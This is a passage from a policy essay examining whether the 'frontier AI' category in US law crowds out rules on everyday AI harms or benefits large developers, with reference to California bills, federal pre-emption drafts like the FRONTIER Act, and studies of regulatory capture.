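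California's 2024 session is harder to judge. SB 1047 drew a great deal of attention that summer. In the month that Governor Newsom vetoed it, he also signed AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942, which requires ways to identify AI-generated content. But AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated decision tools, died in the same session. It might have passed if SB 1047 had not drawn so much attention, but the business groups that opposed it would have done so anyway.

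According to Broadband Breakfast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. SB 53 was one of the 131. By March 2026 another count, cited by Tech Times, had reached 1,561 bills in 45 states, already more than in all of 2024. They covered matters such as discrimination in hiring and lending, manipulated prices, surveillance of workers and chatbots that talk to children. Connecticut, which has no frontier law, passed a broad AI law in May 2026 covering employment, consumers and young people. The governor signed it despite CCIA's request for a veto.

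Legislators were not ignoring everyday harms. But interest in all kinds of AI was growing, and without the frontier debate there might have been more bills on those harms, or better ones. Counting bills also treats a bill that sets up a study group as equal to one that gives people a right to sue.

### Evidence that would show displacement

To show displacement, researchers would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the frontier category. Suppose two groups of similar states each pass ten laws a year on everyday AI harms, and then one group takes up frontier bills. If that group goes on to pass 12 laws a year on everyday harms while the other passes 18, the frontier debate may have displaced six a year, even though the first group's total rose. If both groups reach 18, the displacement claim looks wrong. Researchers would need several years of data and would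 have to account for real states' differences in wealth, politics and the size of their technology industries.

Internal budgets, calendars and emails could be more persuasive, and freedom-of-information laws make some of them available. They could show whether a committee cancelled a hearing on hiring software to make room for one on frontier models, or whether an agency moved staff from discrimination cases to testing for biological weapons. Interviews with legislative staff would help establish whether a bill on everyday harms failed for lack of time or lack of votes.

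The most direct evidence for this objection would be legislators trading away a rule on everyday harms for one on frontier models. Congress considered a similar trade in 2026, in bills that would also have suited many technology companies.

### How companies influence the agenda

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) examines the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about the United States. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies exert power through agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers take up. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and control of the information that reaches policymakers in nine. Companies' status and their influence on the media each came up in seven.

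These numbers show how many experts recognised each method, not how often it works. The sample was also small, and the researchers chose people for their expertise, so 15 out of 17 can't be taken to represent 88% of the field. The study was about policy on general-purpose AI and didn't measure the effect of the word "frontier".

The experts' fears only partly support the claim that the term benefits companies. They worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that gave some goals too much weight. Critics of "frontier AI" describe something close to the third outcome. The first two suggest that many companies would prefer no frontier rules at all, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. A company can also accept the category but try to weaken the powers attached to it. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would have required the government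 to ask a judge before it could stop a model.

### Federal bills that would override state laws

Federal pre-emption, in which an act of Congress overrides state law, is probably the largest benefit on offer. It would spare companies from following different rules in different states. Analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) said major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for it by May 2026.

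The campaign to override state AI laws began without the frontier category. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome. According to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), the accompanying principles dealt with protecting children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. The White House was using these everyday concerns to try to win votes.

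In June, the draft Great American AI Act added frontier rules to the bargain over pre-empting state AI laws. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, the largest developers would have had to undergo audits and publish safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes this as an attempt to make pre-emption politically workable.

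The proposal, which remained a draft, would have reached well beyond catastrophic risk. Saxena reports that Trahan's office named AB 2013 and parts of SB 942 among the laws the proposal would override. AB 2013 concerns training data and SB 942 concerns labelling AI-generated content, so neither is a frontier safety law. This is the clearest instance of the bargain critics fear, in which rules about catastrophe help secure the removal of rules about something else.

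Opponents thought the draft would take away much more. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it traded away "existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, said it would remove protections against algorithmic firing, manipulated wages and surveillance at work. The draft seems less sweeping than they claimed, since Tech Times reports that states would have kept their civil rights, labour and privacy laws and their power over how people use AI.

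The disagreement is partly about how courts would classify a law. Williams and Winters propose requiring that decision software be tested for bias before it is sold. This would protect job applicants when employers use the software, but it would also set requirements for how developers build it. A court might well have treated such a law as regulating development, and the draft would then have blocked it.

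The FRONTIER Act, which replaced this part of the draft in July, has a much narrower clause. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. General laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for children and rules for state purchasing would survive. A law requiring bias tests for hiring software should survive too. The Act would mostly stop states from writing their own frontier laws, so the rules it would displace are closely related to the ones it would create.

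In November Trahan proposed to narrow the clause again, making the federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed rather than a maximum. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within three days, which the clause would otherwise prevent. The change would remove much of the benefit to companies, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

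Groups concerned with catastrophic risk did not welcome the original bargain either. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the June draft's attention to catastrophe but opposed its pre-emption clause, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation. This put them on the same side as the unions and consumer groups. If concern about frontier AI competed with concern about everyday harms, at least some of the catastrophic-risk groups would probably have taken the deal.

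### What the rules cost the companies

The simplest reply to the claim that the term benefits leading companies is that frontier duties fall mainly on them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could pay up to $1 million per violation for each day it broke the rules on transparency or verification, so a single violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million. That maximum would be about 22% of an average year's revenue for a company that only just qualified for the top tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, and a little over 1% for a company earning $30 billion a year. Breaking an emergency order could cost ten times as much per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

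Rules can still help the companies that bear them if they hurt smaller rivals more. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were supporting parts of the FRONTIER Act. It warns that a shortage of licensed verification organisations could create queues that a young company can't survive. But it concedes that only very large developers would need such an organisation, and a start-up's reporting duties are modest for a company that can afford 10^26 operations.

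A barrier to entry therefore seems a weak explanation for the companies' interest, at least in the bill as introduced. A better explanation is that they want a single national rulebook. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a conference in December 2026 that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is whether the country has a harmonised approach. He added that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses, which is probably true, though large companies would also benefit from consistent rules.

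Companies may also benefit, in a way that is harder to measure, because legislators who are discussing whether a model could help to make a pathogen aren't discussing copyright, market power or the wages of people who label data. Those issues affect a developer's profits more directly. This is the displacement argument again, and it needs the same evidence.

### Separate laws for separate harms

Maldonado answers the selection claim by arguing that a frontier law shouldn't try to cover everything. Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data mostly depend on how people use a system, while the dangers that frontier laws address depend more on what the developer has built. She would keep the two sets of laws separate, with cross-references where they overlap. Otherwise the frontier category would become a catch-all, and developers of fairly ordinary models would have to prepare for catastrophes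 their models couldn't cause.

The separate-laws defence is persuasive as advice on drafting a law. An employer can discriminate with a very simple program, so a rule covering only models trained with at least 10^26 operations would miss most of the problem. But separate laws protect people only if legislators pass both kinds. EPIC thinks Colorado's law on automated decisions, one of Maldonado's examples, lost important protections in 2026. Critics have good reason to distrust the defence when a legislator cites it while voting against the other laws.

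Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored Utah's frontier bill, said at the December conference that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, EPIC's president, wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that states have adopted.

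Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes a practical case for keeping AI policy focused mainly on the frontier in the short term. He gives the familiar reasons that few companies build frontier systems and that new dangers are most likely to appear there first. He adds that a government can keep track of so few companies without hiring many new officials, and that their safety practices may become a standard for the rest of the industry. He also expects the cost of a given capability to fall about tenfold in a year, so a regulator who watches the frontier can see what many more people will soon be able to do.

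These are good reasons for a government with few experts to start with frontier companies. They are weaker reasons to put off work on discrimination, because much of that work falls to existing civil rights and consumer agencies, which don't need to know how to test a model for biological risks. Ball doesn't argue against regulating how people use AI, but he thinks such rules can easily become onerous and that even good ones wouldn't be enough.

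Ball's own scheme would protect frontier developers from liability when customers misused their models, provided the developers chose to submit to government-authorised private bodies. He designed it for the gravest harms, meaning physical injury and loss of property, but would let policymakers add algorithmic bias. Developers would then also be protected from claims under civil rights law. People worried about discrimination might therefore be better off if the frontier rules left bias out.
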